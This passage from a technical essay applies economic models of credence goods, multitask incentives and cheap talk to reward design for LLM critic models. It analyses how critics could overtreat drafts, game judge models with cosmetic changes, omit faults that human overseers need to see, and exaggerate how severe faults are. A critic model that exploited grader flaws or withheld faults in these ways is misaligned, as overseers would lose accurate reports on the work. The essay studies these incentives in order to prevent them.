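| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4 | 3.3 |

A one-sentence instruction almost eliminated undertreatment, which had been near-universal. The customers did little to discipline the experts, because they bought whenever prices were low enough and ignored the margins. Even the expert with no stated objective had a prompt telling it to play a participant and find a strategy, so its behaviour doesn't show how the model would treat someone who simply asked for advice.

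These experiments are weak evidence about trained critics because the language models in them read a description of the game and its payoffs, whereas a critic like CTRL's reads only a task and a draft. But the failure of the economic model's assumption about indifference does carry over, since a language model with nothing to gain from the wrong treatment may choose it anyway.

### What the improvement reward pays for

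A dentist is paid for work done, and so can make money by filling a healthy tooth. A critic with an improvement reward is rewarded only for the improvement the grader measures. If a draft is already perfect, no revision can score higher, so a critic that recommends changes earns nothing at best.

The comparison is closer when a draft does have a fault. Suppose a faulty draft scores 0, a repaired one scores 1, and the critic can recommend either a small fix or a complete rewrite. Suppose also, for now, that the reviser carries out either one perfectly.

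| What the draft needs | Reward for a small fix | Reward for a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A small fix | 1 | 1 |
| A rewrite | 0 | 1 |

This table is the same as the one Dulleck and Kerschbamer use for the customer's benefit, apart from the units. The critic's reward therefore matches the customer's gain from the repair before subtracting its price.

A critic earns nothing for undertreatment, so the reward deters it as liability would. Overcharging has no direct counterpart, because exaggerating a fault doesn't change the revision's score. The closest equivalent is the credit a critic receives for gains the reviser would have made without a critique. Dulleck and Kerschbamer treat overcharging as a pure transfer from customer to expert. This credit is similar because it doesn't change which critique earns the most.

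The critic earns exactly as much for overtreatment as for the right treatment, so it has equal margins. It also resembles an expert who is under liability and charges one price for everything, except that the expert avoids needless work because it costs money. The critic loses nothing by asking for a rewrite, since the reviser does the work and other people have to read, test and maintain the result. As with the insured computer repairs, neither party to the decision is worse off for the extra work, although the repair shop profits from it and the critic doesn't.

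If two critiques always earn the same reward, training does not systematically favour either. The critic's choice then depends on habits from its earlier training, and the experiments with language models give little reason to assume those habits are good.

If a critic would otherwise be indifferent between recommending a small fix and a rewrite, uncertainty about how serious the fault is can lead it to recommend the rewrite. Suppose a small fix has a 70% chance of being enough, while a rewrite would succeed 80% of the time whatever the fault. The critic's average reward is 0.7 for recommending the small fix and 0.8 for recommending the rewrite, so it should recommend the rewrite, even though a small fix would have been enough in seven cases out of ten.

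Whether this is overtreatment depends on the cost of the larger change. If the small fix costs the equivalent of 0.05 points and the rewrite 0.25, the small fix is better, with a net value of 0.65 against 0.55. A developer can make the critic take this into account by subtracting the cost of the change from its reward:

$$R = S(y_1) - S(y_0) - k(y_0, y_1)$$

Here $k(y_0, y_1)$ measures the work needed to turn the draft into the revision, estimated perhaps from the amount of text changed. It penalizes the critic for that work, just as a mechanic who charges a single price already bears the cost of the repair.

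Setting the charge for a rewrite too high would cause undertreatment instead. Suppose a small fix has only a 40% chance of being enough. With the right charges, the critic earns 0.35 on average for recommending the small fix and 0.55 for recommending a rewrite. If the developer doubles the charge for a rewrite to 0.5, the critic earns only 0.3 for recommending one, so it does better by recommending a small fix that will probably fail.

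The heavier rewriting that followed CTRL's training is consistent with some overtreatment, but the imitation stage may have caused it instead of the reward. A developer could test this by planting one small bug in each of many working programs and measuring how much of each program the reviser changes. If the reward encourages overtreatment, the changes should grow during reinforcement learning even though the bugs stay small.

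### When needless work earns a reward

Needless work can still earn the critic something if the scoring is noisy, lopsided or blind to harm.

Suppose a change leaves an essay exactly as good as before, but a judge model scores the revision 5 points higher half the time and 5 points lower the other half. The average improvement is zero, so the critic gains nothing on average by recommending the change. But if the developer rounds negative improvements up to zero, the change earns 2.5 points on average, which gives the critic an incentive to recommend it.

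The choice of drafts can have the same effect without any rounding. Suppose the developer sends the critic only drafts that score below 70, and some of these would average 70 if scored repeatedly but happened to score 65. If the critic approves such a draft, the score stays at 65 and the improvement is zero. If the critic recommends a pointless change, the judge scores the text again, and the new score averages 70, so the critic gains an average of 5 points without improving the draft. The developer can prevent this by having the judge score approved drafts again too.

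When a reward gives more weight to improvements than to damage, as the modified reward in *Critique-RL* does, the critic can earn reward for changes that do more harm than good. By contrast, a mechanic who damages a sound car under a liability rule has to repair it.

If the grader doesn't detect harm, the critic loses no reward for recommending needless changes, but it gains reward only if those changes raise the score. Suppose the critic recommends padding an essay. The padding makes the essay 2 points worse for readers but leads the judge model to overrate it by an extra 3 points, so the score rises by 1 point and the critic is rewarded for making the essay worse. This is the closest counterpart to the mechanic's profit from replacing a part that still works, and it requires a flaw in the grader.

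### Where the comparison fails

Verifiability carries over to critic models, but it does little by itself. Anyone who has both the draft and the revision can list every change, and so can tell which treatment the draft received. But the improvement reward doesn't use this information. A developer has to use it deliberately, for example by penalizing larger changes.

Liability applies to the critic only for faults the grader can detect. In the credence-goods model, the customer always knows whether the car works. Dulleck and colleagues mention a second line of research that uses the same term for products such as organic food, whose buyers can observe neither what they got nor whether it did them any good. A program with a thorough test suite is like the car. A research report scored by a judge model may be more like organic food, because a major fault can survive the revision unnoticed, in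 which case the reward no longer rules out undertreatment.

In the economic model, margins become equal because customers study the price list and can refuse to buy. A critic posts no prices and has no customers to lose, so competition can't push it toward honest treatment. But the developer can set the reward for every outcome directly and doesn't need customers who understand margins. Neither the students nor GPT-5.1 could be relied on to use margins.

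The expert in the model also knows what is wrong and can always fix it. CTRL's trained critic seldom got a wrong draft repaired, and a mechanic liable for failed repairs could not stay in business long at that success rate. Most of the critic's failures probably reflect a lack of skill rather than a choice to do less than was needed.

Finally, a treatment in the model either works or doesn't, whereas many graders give partial credit. Suppose a program fails six of its ten tests because of one major fault, and a quick patch gets three of them to pass. The critic earns a reward of 0.3 even though three tests still fail, but a mechanic under liability would have to keep working until the car ran.

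## Does the reward steer the critic toward easy fixes?

A critic may recommend a quick patch and leave a major fault in place because the patch has the higher expected reward. A reward equal to the average gain in score favours the advice with the largest expected gain, whether or not the fix is easy. Easy fixes are favoured more when the reward counts only whether the revision beats the original, not by how much, or when the grader detects changes in style more readily than changes in substance.

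### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the general problem. A bonus makes people work harder, but when a job has several parts, it also affects how they divide their attention among them. In the paper's example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

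In one version of their model, a building contractor divides time between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and something the homeowner can't, such as attention to detail. An hour of either is equally hard for the contractor, so even a small bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to spend every hour on it. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This works because the contractor is assumed to willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks.

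The conclusion is less drastic if the two kinds of work don't compete so directly. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. $C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of further unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast that same cost rises as the agent does more measured work. Suppose $B_1 = B_2 = 1$ and $C_{22} = 2$. The best bonus is 0.5 if the tasks compete, with $C_{12} = 1$, and 1.5 if doing one makes the other easier, with $C_{12} = -1$.

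Looking for fixes that the grader can detect may help a critic find others, or it may crowd them out. Tracing a program line by line to find a bug that the tests catch may also reveal one that they miss. But a critique has limited room, and the reviser may not act on every suggestion. Li and colleagues' critic is instructed to make at most two suggestions, and the reviser in the martial-arts example used only scattered pieces of an ambitious critique. Under these limits, the critic is likely to leave out suggestions whose benefit the grader can't detect.

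Under a constant reward, the critic keeps the habits it already had. A developer who wants to weaken the incentive to cause improvement without removing it can't do so by halving the reward, at least in versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation halves too, so the update stays the same. The developer would have to penalize drift from the starting model more heavily or train the critic less.

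### When the reward counts wins

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* calls its method RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization) and rewards the critic for how often the revision beats the draft. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the reviser writes five revisions from each critique. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares every revision with the draft once in each order, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critique's reward is the average of the ten verdicts. The outcome-gain reward that Kim and colleagues compared with TAISCORE uses the same three values.

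A reward based on win rate doesn't depend on the size of a gain. Suppose a critic can recommend either a polish or a repair. The polish adds 0.02 to the draft's score, and the judge prefers the polished text 95% of the time. The repair adds 0.40 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers the score by 0.10. The repair's average gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.20, ten times the polish's, but it wins only 60% of its comparisons, so the critic earns 0.60 for the repair and 0.95 for the polish. If the reward were the improvement in score, the repair would earn more on average whenever its chance of success was above 24%. With the win rate, that chance must be above 95%.

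RCO's training turns such differences in reward into large changes in the critic's behaviour. It trains the critic toward a target that multiplies each critique's original probability by $e^{R/0.1}$, where $R$ is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the polish and the repair start out equally likely, the polish ends up about 33 times ($e^{3.5}$) as likely as the repair. If the reward were the average gain, the repair would end up about six times as likely as the polish.

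The problem disappears when an answer can only be right or wrong. The gain is then 1, 0 or −1, and the win-rate reward from an accurate judge is $(1 + \text{gain})/2$, which ranks critiques in the same order as the improvement reward. So a win-rate reward should distort a critic's advice on essays more than its advice on arithmetic.

The experiments tested RCO on five critics and five kinds of task. GPT-4 compared new revisions with their drafts and separately rated the revisions on a ten-point scale. For the critic based on Llama-3-8B, the win rate (counting ties as half) rose from 75.8% to 84.3%, and the average rating rose from 6.33 to 6.62. Because the scales differ, the table makes the gains easier to compare by measuring each score from the point where revisions are no better than drafts, which is 50% for the win rate and the draft's own rating for the average rating.

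| Task | Win rate before → after training (%) | Growth of margin over 50% | Rating gain over draft, before → after | Growth of rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.8 → 87.0 | 43% | 0.79 → 0.94 | 19% |
| Summaries | 78.4 → 86.0 | 27% | 1.08 → 1.22 | 13% |
| Question answering | 82.0 → 94.2 | 38% | 1.22 → 1.70 | 39% |
| Mathematics | 69.8 → 76.2 | 32% | 0.68 → 1.11 | 63% |
| Code | 73.1 → 78.3 | 23% | 1.66 → 1.91 | 15% |
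| All tasks | 75.8 → 84.3 | 33% | 1.08 → 1.37 | 27% |

Overall, the two measures grew by similar proportions. In dialogue and summaries, where quality comes in degrees, the win rate grew about twice as fast as the rating, while in mathematics the rating grew faster. In dialogue, the win rate grew faster for all five critics. A preference for small, safe changes would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that rarely gives ratings much above 7, and the results for code don't fit it well.

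RCO taught the critic to do more than polish. When feedback came from the trained critic rather than the same critic before training, the share of correct answers rose from 25.4% to 32.3% on MATH and from 58.1% to 71.0% on GSM8K. The share of programs passing their tests on MBPP, a set of simple exercises, rose from 39.3% to 41.1%. But these tasks have right and wrong answers, and on such tasks the win rate and the improvement reward agree.

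Three doctoral students also compared revisions of 200 answers. They preferred the trained critic's revisions 49% of the time and the untrained critic's 26.5%, with the rest ties. The trained critic's lead was among the clearest in dialogue, at 55% to 22.5%. In question answering, where GPT-4's win rate was highest, the students slightly preferred the untrained critic's revisions, by 17 answers to 15. Like GPT-4's win rates, the students' preferences only count wins, so they confirm that the trained critic's revisions were better but don't measure by how much.

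The students liked the trained critic's feedback partly because the reviser could follow it. A comparison critic, trained on a judge's preferences between critiques, wrote more thorough analyses with vaguer suggestions. In one case it told the reviser to cite academic studies, which led the reviser to make things up. Some preference for feasible advice is therefore good. A developer could test whether RCO makes this preference too strong by planting one serious fault and several trivial ones in each draft, then checking whether the critic mentions the serious one less often as training goes on.

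### When the reward favours perfection

Li and colleagues had the opposite worry, that a critic would neglect the last few faults in a nearly perfect draft. Their method, ECHO, trains a critic together with an agent that shops on a simulated website, does household tasks, runs simulated science experiments or searches for answers. A plain improvement reward treats a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 like one from 0.10 to 0.15, although the first is usually harder to achieve. ECHO therefore weights each small gain at score $s$ by $1/(1-s+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that keeps the weight finite at a perfect score. Adding up the weighted gains from the draft's score to the revision's gives

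$$R = \ln\frac{1 - S(y_0) + \eta}{1 - S(y_1) + \eta}$$

The experiments use $\eta = 0.1$. At that value, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05.

But those two gains belong to different drafts, so GRPO never compares them. The draft's score cancels as before, which leaves $-\ln(1 - S(y_1) + \eta)$. The logarithm therefore only changes how far apart the rewards for different revisions of one draft are. It has no effect on the household tasks, where the agent either succeeds or fails and the reward for revising a given draft takes only two values. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same whatever those two values are.

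On tasks with partial credit, the logarithm gives the critic an incentive to take risks. This follows from the formula, but Li and colleagues don't report that it happened. The reward rises more steeply as the score approaches 1, so a chance of a perfect score can outweigh a larger chance of a poor one. Suppose the draft in the earlier example scores 0.55 and there is a third option, a rewrite with an even chance of scoring 1.00 or 0.40.

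| Reward | Polish | Repair | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average improvement | 0.02 | **0.20** | 0.15 |
| ECHO's logarithm ($\eta = 0.1$) | 0.04 | 0.71 | **0.73** |

Each reward favours different advice, and only the plain improvement reward favours the advice with the best average result.

The smaller $\eta$ is, the more the reward favors risk. With $\eta = 0.1$, an even chance of 1.00 or 0.70 is worth as much as a certain 0.90, and an even chance of 1.00 or 0.75 is worth more, although its average is only 0.875. With $\eta = 0.01$, an even chance of 1.00 or 0 is also worth more than a certain 0.90. A developer who copied the formula with a smaller $\eta$ could be rewarding a critic for advice that ruins half the drafts.

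In the experiments, the logarithm helped. The table shows the agent's final scores on the two tasks with partial credit.

| Agent | Task | Without a critic | Critic with linear reward | Critic with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Shopping | 82.4 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 79.1 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shopping | 83.6 | 86.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

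Li and colleagues argue that the logarithm matters more for shopping because the agent gets closer to a perfect score there. The larger agent did gain more from the logarithm in shopping, but the smaller one gained more in science. For a fixed agent, no critic could achieve a higher average score than one that fully maximised the linear reward, so the logarithm must have helped by changing how the critic and the agent learned. If it also made the critic take more risks, the harm was smaller than that benefit.

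ECHO's critic started with easy advice. Early in training, 62% of its critiques in the shopping task gave only general guidance and 13% identified a precise error. By the end, the shares were 9% and 42%. The science task showed a similar shift. The search task scored answers by a nearly exact match, and Li and colleagues suspect that rapid early progress there came from correcting the format of the agent's answers. General guidance and format corrections were sensible priorities while the agent still struggled with the basics, and the critic moved on as the agent improved. Li and colleagues didn't count the kinds of critique under the linear reward, so the logarithmic reward may not have caused the shift.

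### Advice that raises the score but not the quality

An easy fix may be worth nothing if it raises only the grader's score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a model's instructions were rewritten to earn higher scores from a judge model. One rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

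*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, says that when judge models assess code, they give too much weight to idiomatic names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little to defects that appear only when the program runs. A critic rewarded by such a judge could earn a higher reward by recommending better variable names than by finding a crash. A test suite has the opposite bias because it ignores names.

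Changes in presentation alone can raise an AI judge's scores. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) revised the presentation of scientific papers while keeping their scientific content fixed, and scores from AI reviewers rose by 1.21 points on average. Repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. Clearer writing deserves some credit, but the AI reviewers also judged the scientific contributions to be stronger, often repeating the papers' own claims about their importance.

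This makes it hard to interpret the gains from systems that revise papers using an AI reviewer's advice. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), such revisions raised the average score by 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53. Scores from different reviewers aren't strictly comparable, but presentation alone could plausibly account for that gain. The 6.53 is also an average over the best-scoring version of each paper, so it includes some lucky scores. Scores from a second AI reviewer showed the same upward trend, which *AppliedScientist* takes as evidence that the papers really improved.

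Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. The model was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Models from other families then judged the wrong answers it gave before and after training.

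| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44 | 55 |

The new errors also convinced judges not used in training, so a revision that a second judge approves may still only look better. The experiment had no critic, and Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason and got 84% of its answers right, the judge overestimated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. A critic is therefore most likely to benefit from making answers more convincing when the reviser often fails to make them correct.

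Whether a critic can find exploits by trial and error depends on how it is trained. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce only empty openings, such as "Thought process:", because the same judge that RCO uses kept rewarding them. But RCO's critic learned from a fixed collection of critiques written before training began, so it couldn't try new exploits and build on the ones that worked. CTRL's and ECHO's critics keep writing new critiques as they learn, so they could do this if a weak judge graded the revisions. ECHO's critic also reads the scoring criteria and is told to treat the official score as correct and final, which keeps its advice relevant if the grader is sound but would steer it toward the grader's flaws if there are any.

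Changing a paper's presentation can improve it rather than exploit the reward. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to revise the wording of scientific papers, without altering any results, to satisfy another model's criteria. They had chosen those criteria for their ability to predict citations. Human experts preferred the revised paper 79% of the time. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, also found real improvements when AI reviews guided revisions, especially in weaker papers. But unlike human reviewers, their AI reviewers favoured papers written by AI. They also kept giving low scores to papers on risk and fairness that people considered valuable. An author who followed such scores could improve a paper's prose and still be steered away from a worthwhile subject.

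Zhou found one effective safeguard for tasks with definite answers, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer. An essay or a research report has no single answer for the judge to commit to, so a developer would have to check some revisions in another way, such as having experts look for the faults the critic claimed to have fixed.

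### Comments that people act on

When the reviser is a person, there may be no test suite to score the result. A convenient alternative is to count how many of the critic's comments lead to a change, such as the share of a code reviewer's comments that programmers act on. This measure discourages comments that programmers recognise as false or can't understand. But like the win rate, it gives a trivial success the same weight as an important one.

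Suppose a critic makes eight comments about names, each worth 0.01 if a programmer acts on it, and two about the program's design, each worth 0.30. Programmers act on 90% of the naming comments and 40% of the design comments.

| Comments made | Share acted on (%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Names and design | 80 | 0.312 |
| Design only | 40 | 0.240 |
| Names only | 90 | 0.072 |

The critic gets its best result by dropping the comments about design, which account for more than three quarters of the value.

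ECHO's records show that advice can become easier to follow without becoming more useful. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each new attempt resolved the issue the critic had raised. In the shopping task, the share of attempts that did rose from 75% early in training to 94% in the middle, but the average gain from a critique fell from 6.5 points to 5.4. In the science task, the share fell from 92% in the middle to 90% at the end, while the average gain rose from 3.7 to 3.8. The agent was improving throughout, which left less to gain from each critique, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the critic at different stages. Still, the share of resolved issues alone would not have shown how the average gain changed in either task.

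If a critic is rewarded for the share of its comments that programmers act on, a new comment raises the critic's expected reward only if programmers are more likely to act on it than on the critic's average comment. A critic whose comments are acted on 80% of the time would score higher by not mentioning a possible security flaw if programmers had only a 50% chance of acting on the warning. Rewarding the number of comments acted on would remove this penalty for raising difficult issues, but the critic could then increase its reward by splitting one suggestion into several or adding trivial ones.

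## What would the critic leave out?

A critic rewarded for improvement loses reward by omitting a fault only if mentioning it would have raised the revision's score. It therefore has no incentive to report faults that the reviser can't repair or the grader can't detect, although these may be the faults a human overseer most needs to know about.

Suppose a model's draft of a currency conversion program has three faults. It rounds some prices wrongly, which makes two of ten tests fail. It uses year-old exchange rates, and the reviser can't look up new ones. It also copies customers' card numbers into a log file, which no test checks. Reporting the rounding error can raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0, but reporting the old rates or the card numbers doesn't change the score.

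If reporting a problem carries even a small risk of a worse revision, the critic gets a higher average reward by leaving it out. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of this draft, and all eight lead the reviser to fix the rounding. Four of them also mention the card numbers, and after one of those four the reviser rewrites the payment code and breaks half the tests. That critique gets a reward of 0.5, and the other seven get 1.0. In GRPO, the average advantage is then −0.38 for the four critiques that mention the card numbers and +0.38 for the other four. If nothing had broken, all eight rewards would have been equal and the critic would have learned nothing from this draft. So on average, training discourages the critic from mentioning the card numbers.

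A separate reward for correct verdicts doesn't solve this. A critic that calls the draft incorrect because of the rounding error earns that reward in full without mentioning the card numbers. Once the rounding is fixed, the program passes every test, so the grader counts it as correct. A critic that still calls it incorrect because of the card numbers then loses the reward.

The critic can also be rewarded for not reporting a fault that the grader does detect. Suppose a draft passes eight of ten tests and the critic has correctly located the bug. If the critic reports it, the reviser has a 20% chance of fixing everything and a 30% chance of breaking three more tests. The average change in score is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.05, so the critic earns more by approving the draft. Scoring each draft only as a pass or a fail would remove this incentive, because a failing draft can't score any lower.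 It wouldn't help with a fault like the logged card numbers, because revising a draft that passes every test can't raise its score and might lower it.

Such omissions matter because people who check a model's work rely on critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Participants found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they could read eight critiques by a model. A critic trained to write only what helps a reviser might not help people find flaws in this way.

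A developer could have the critic write a second report that only the overseer reads. Reporting the card numbers there would carry no risk, but it would also bring no reward. The critic would have no incentive either way, like the expert with equal margins, so what it wrote would depend on its habits.

### How much an exaggerating adviser can convey

A critic that does mention a fault can still misstate how serious it is. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when an adviser and a listener want somewhat different things, the adviser's cheap talk reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

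To apply their model to a critic, let a fault's severity $\theta$ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The critic observes $\theta$ and sends a message, and the reviser then chooses an amount of revision $a$. Suppose the revision improves the draft by

$$2(\theta + b)\,a - a^2$$

and costs the reviser $2b$ per unit. The critic is rewarded for the improvement and doesn't bear the cost, so it does best when $a = \theta + b$. The reviser, who does bear the cost, does best when $a = \theta$. The bias $b$ is how much more revision the critic wants.

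The critic's reports can't stay exactly honest if the reviser adapts. With $b = 0.1$, if the reviser believed every report, the critic would report a severity of 0.5 as 0.6. Once the reviser came to expect this, it would subtract 0.1, and the critic would then have to exaggerate more.

Rough categories can survive. Suppose the critic calls a fault "minor" if its severity is below some cut-off $t$ and "serious" otherwise. On hearing "minor", the reviser knows only that the severity is between 0 and $t$, and chooses $t/2$. On hearing "serious", the reviser chooses $(1+t)/2$. For the critic to use the words honestly, it must be indifferent between them when the severity is exactly $t$. Its preferred amount of revision, $t + b$, must then lie halfway between the reviser's two responses:

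$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.3, and the reviser chooses 0.15 if the critic says "minor" and 0.65 if it says "serious". A critic that observes a severity of 0.2 wants 0.3 units of revision. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, it says "minor". The categories are credible because exaggerating would lead to much more revision than the critic wants.

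A third category is impossible at this level of bias. The same condition applies at each boundary, so each range must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, three ranges would have lengths $\ell$, $\ell + 0.4$ and $\ell + 0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even if $\ell$ is zero. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), shows that $n$ categories are possible only if $1/n > 2b(n-1)$. The table gives the most informative outcome for several levels of bias. The last column shows how much the message reduces the variance of the reviser's estimate of severity.

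| Bias $b$ | Credible categories | Cut-offs | Uncertainty removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | – | 0 |

When $b$ reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero. The critic would call every fault serious, so the word carries no information and the reviser always chooses 0.5.

In this model, the critic leaves out detail, mostly about the worst faults. With $b = 0.1$, the reviser can't distinguish a severity of 0.35 from one of 0.95. If the critic's reward favored less revision than the reviser's, the critic would instead leave out detail about the mild faults. With a bias of −0.1, the cut-off is 0.7, so the critic could single out the most severe faults but not rank the others.

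This also hurts the critic, whose average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact severity. A developer can remove the problem by deducting the cost of the revision from the critic's reward, as in the earlier remedy for overtreatment. That sets $b$ to zero, so the critic has no reason to misstate severity.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a slightly unreliable channel can let more information through. With $b = 0.1$, if a random message replaces the critic's about once in 126 times, a third category becomes possible and the reviser's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. When the critic reports a mild fault, a reviser who allows for garbling revises more than the report would warrant. This is closer to what the critic wants, so the critic has less reason to exaggerate.

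*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) considers decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and finds an equilibrium in which the listener does exactly what the adviser would have chosen. Revising a long program may resemble this more than it resembles choosing a number between 0 and 1. If so, less information is lost, but the critic effectively decides how much to revise.

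### Revisers that never learn to doubt

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener works out what the adviser gains from each message and discounts it accordingly. A reviser with frozen weights, like CTRL's, can't learn to do this. It responds to a given critique the same way throughout training, however much the critic comes to exaggerate. *Critique-RL* also freezes its reviser, but first trains it to follow critiques faithfully.

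Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add such trusting listeners to the model. If a share $\alpha$ of the listeners believes every report literally and the rest see through it, an adviser who cares about the average response reports

$$\theta + \frac{b}{\alpha}$$

If $b = 0.1$ and half the listeners are credulous, the adviser overstates severity by 0.2. The credulous listeners revise by 0.2 too much, while the sceptical ones subtract the exaggeration and revise by the right amount. The average revision is therefore 0.1 too large, which is exactly what the adviser wanted.

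For a critic with one fully trusting reviser, $\alpha$ is 1. The critic reports $\theta + 0.1$, and the reviser always does 0.1 more than it should. The reviser's average loss is at most 0.01, about a third of what the sceptical reviser loses by receiving only "minor" or "serious". With these payoffs, trusting an exaggerating critic is better than doubting it if the bias is below about 0.29.

A real reviser may discount every report by a fixed proportion. If it made half the change each report called for, the critic could maximize its reward by doubling the change it asked for. Kartik and colleagues allow for such partly naive listeners, who suspect exaggeration but don't correct for it properly. The adviser still gets the average response it prefers.

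These results assume a scale with no upper limit. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study a scale with a maximum, which fits severity ratings better. The adviser then reveals low severities exactly, but reports of high ones bunch together at the top of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani cite laboratory experiments with the same pattern, in which advisers inflated their reports, the reports conveyed more information than standard theory predicts, and the highest reports were the least informative.

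Their model also implies that warning listeners can backfire. With $b = 0.1$, reducing the credulous share from 50% to 20% raises the exaggeration from 0.2 to 0.5. The adviser can then reveal severities exactly only up to 0.5 at best, down from 0.8. Reducing the adviser's bias has no such drawback. A developer who trains the reviser to distrust the critic, or trains the two together, which lets distrust develop, may therefore lose information that a trusting reviser would have received.

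An overseer who knows the critic's bias can subtract it to correct for exaggeration, but can't correct for omissions this way. If a critique doesn't mention card numbers, the overseer can't tell from it whether the program logs them.

### Comparisons are harder to inflate

An adviser with known motives can still be informative if it reports on more than one thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on cheap talk, though, no message is informative if the adviser always wants the same one of two actions. A critic that wants a single fault revised as much as possible is in this position, because it would always call the fault severe.

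Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) showed that the adviser's position improves when there are two or more issues. Suppose a draft has one fault in its logic and another in its layout, with independent severities, and the critic wants as much total revision as possible. If the critic truthfully names the worse fault, the reviser estimates that fault's severity at 2/3 and the other's at 1/3. The two estimates add up to 1 whichever fault the critic names, so it gains nothing by lying.

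This works even if the critic cares about one fault more. Suppose a unit of revision to the logic is worth twice as much to it as a unit to the layout. Under the simple rule it would always name the logic, for a payoff of 5/3 instead of 4/3. But the reviser can read "the layout is worse" as a statement about a different dividing line, namely that the layout's severity exceeds 0.5 by more than 0.65 times as much as the logic's does (either amount can be negative). The two messages then lead to these estimates:

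| Message | Estimated severity of logic | Estimated severity of layout | Critic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic is worse | 0.61 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| Layout is worse | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.5 |

The critic is again indifferent. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study how much an adviser with known motives can gain from such talk.

In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, most people showed limited reluctance to lie, and decision makers partly discounted recommendations they had reason to suspect. Making the adviser's incentives transparent could improve communication, but it didn't ensure unbiased advice.

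As with equal margins, an indifferent critic may still name the wrong fault. A frozen reviser would also treat both faults as severe if the critic called them severe. A developer can prevent the critic from calling both severe by requiring it to rank the faults it reports instead of rating each one. Moving one fault up the list then moves another down, but the critic can still omit a fault.

### When the adviser can prove it

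*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. A critic is in roughly this position if it must support each claim with evidence that anyone can check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

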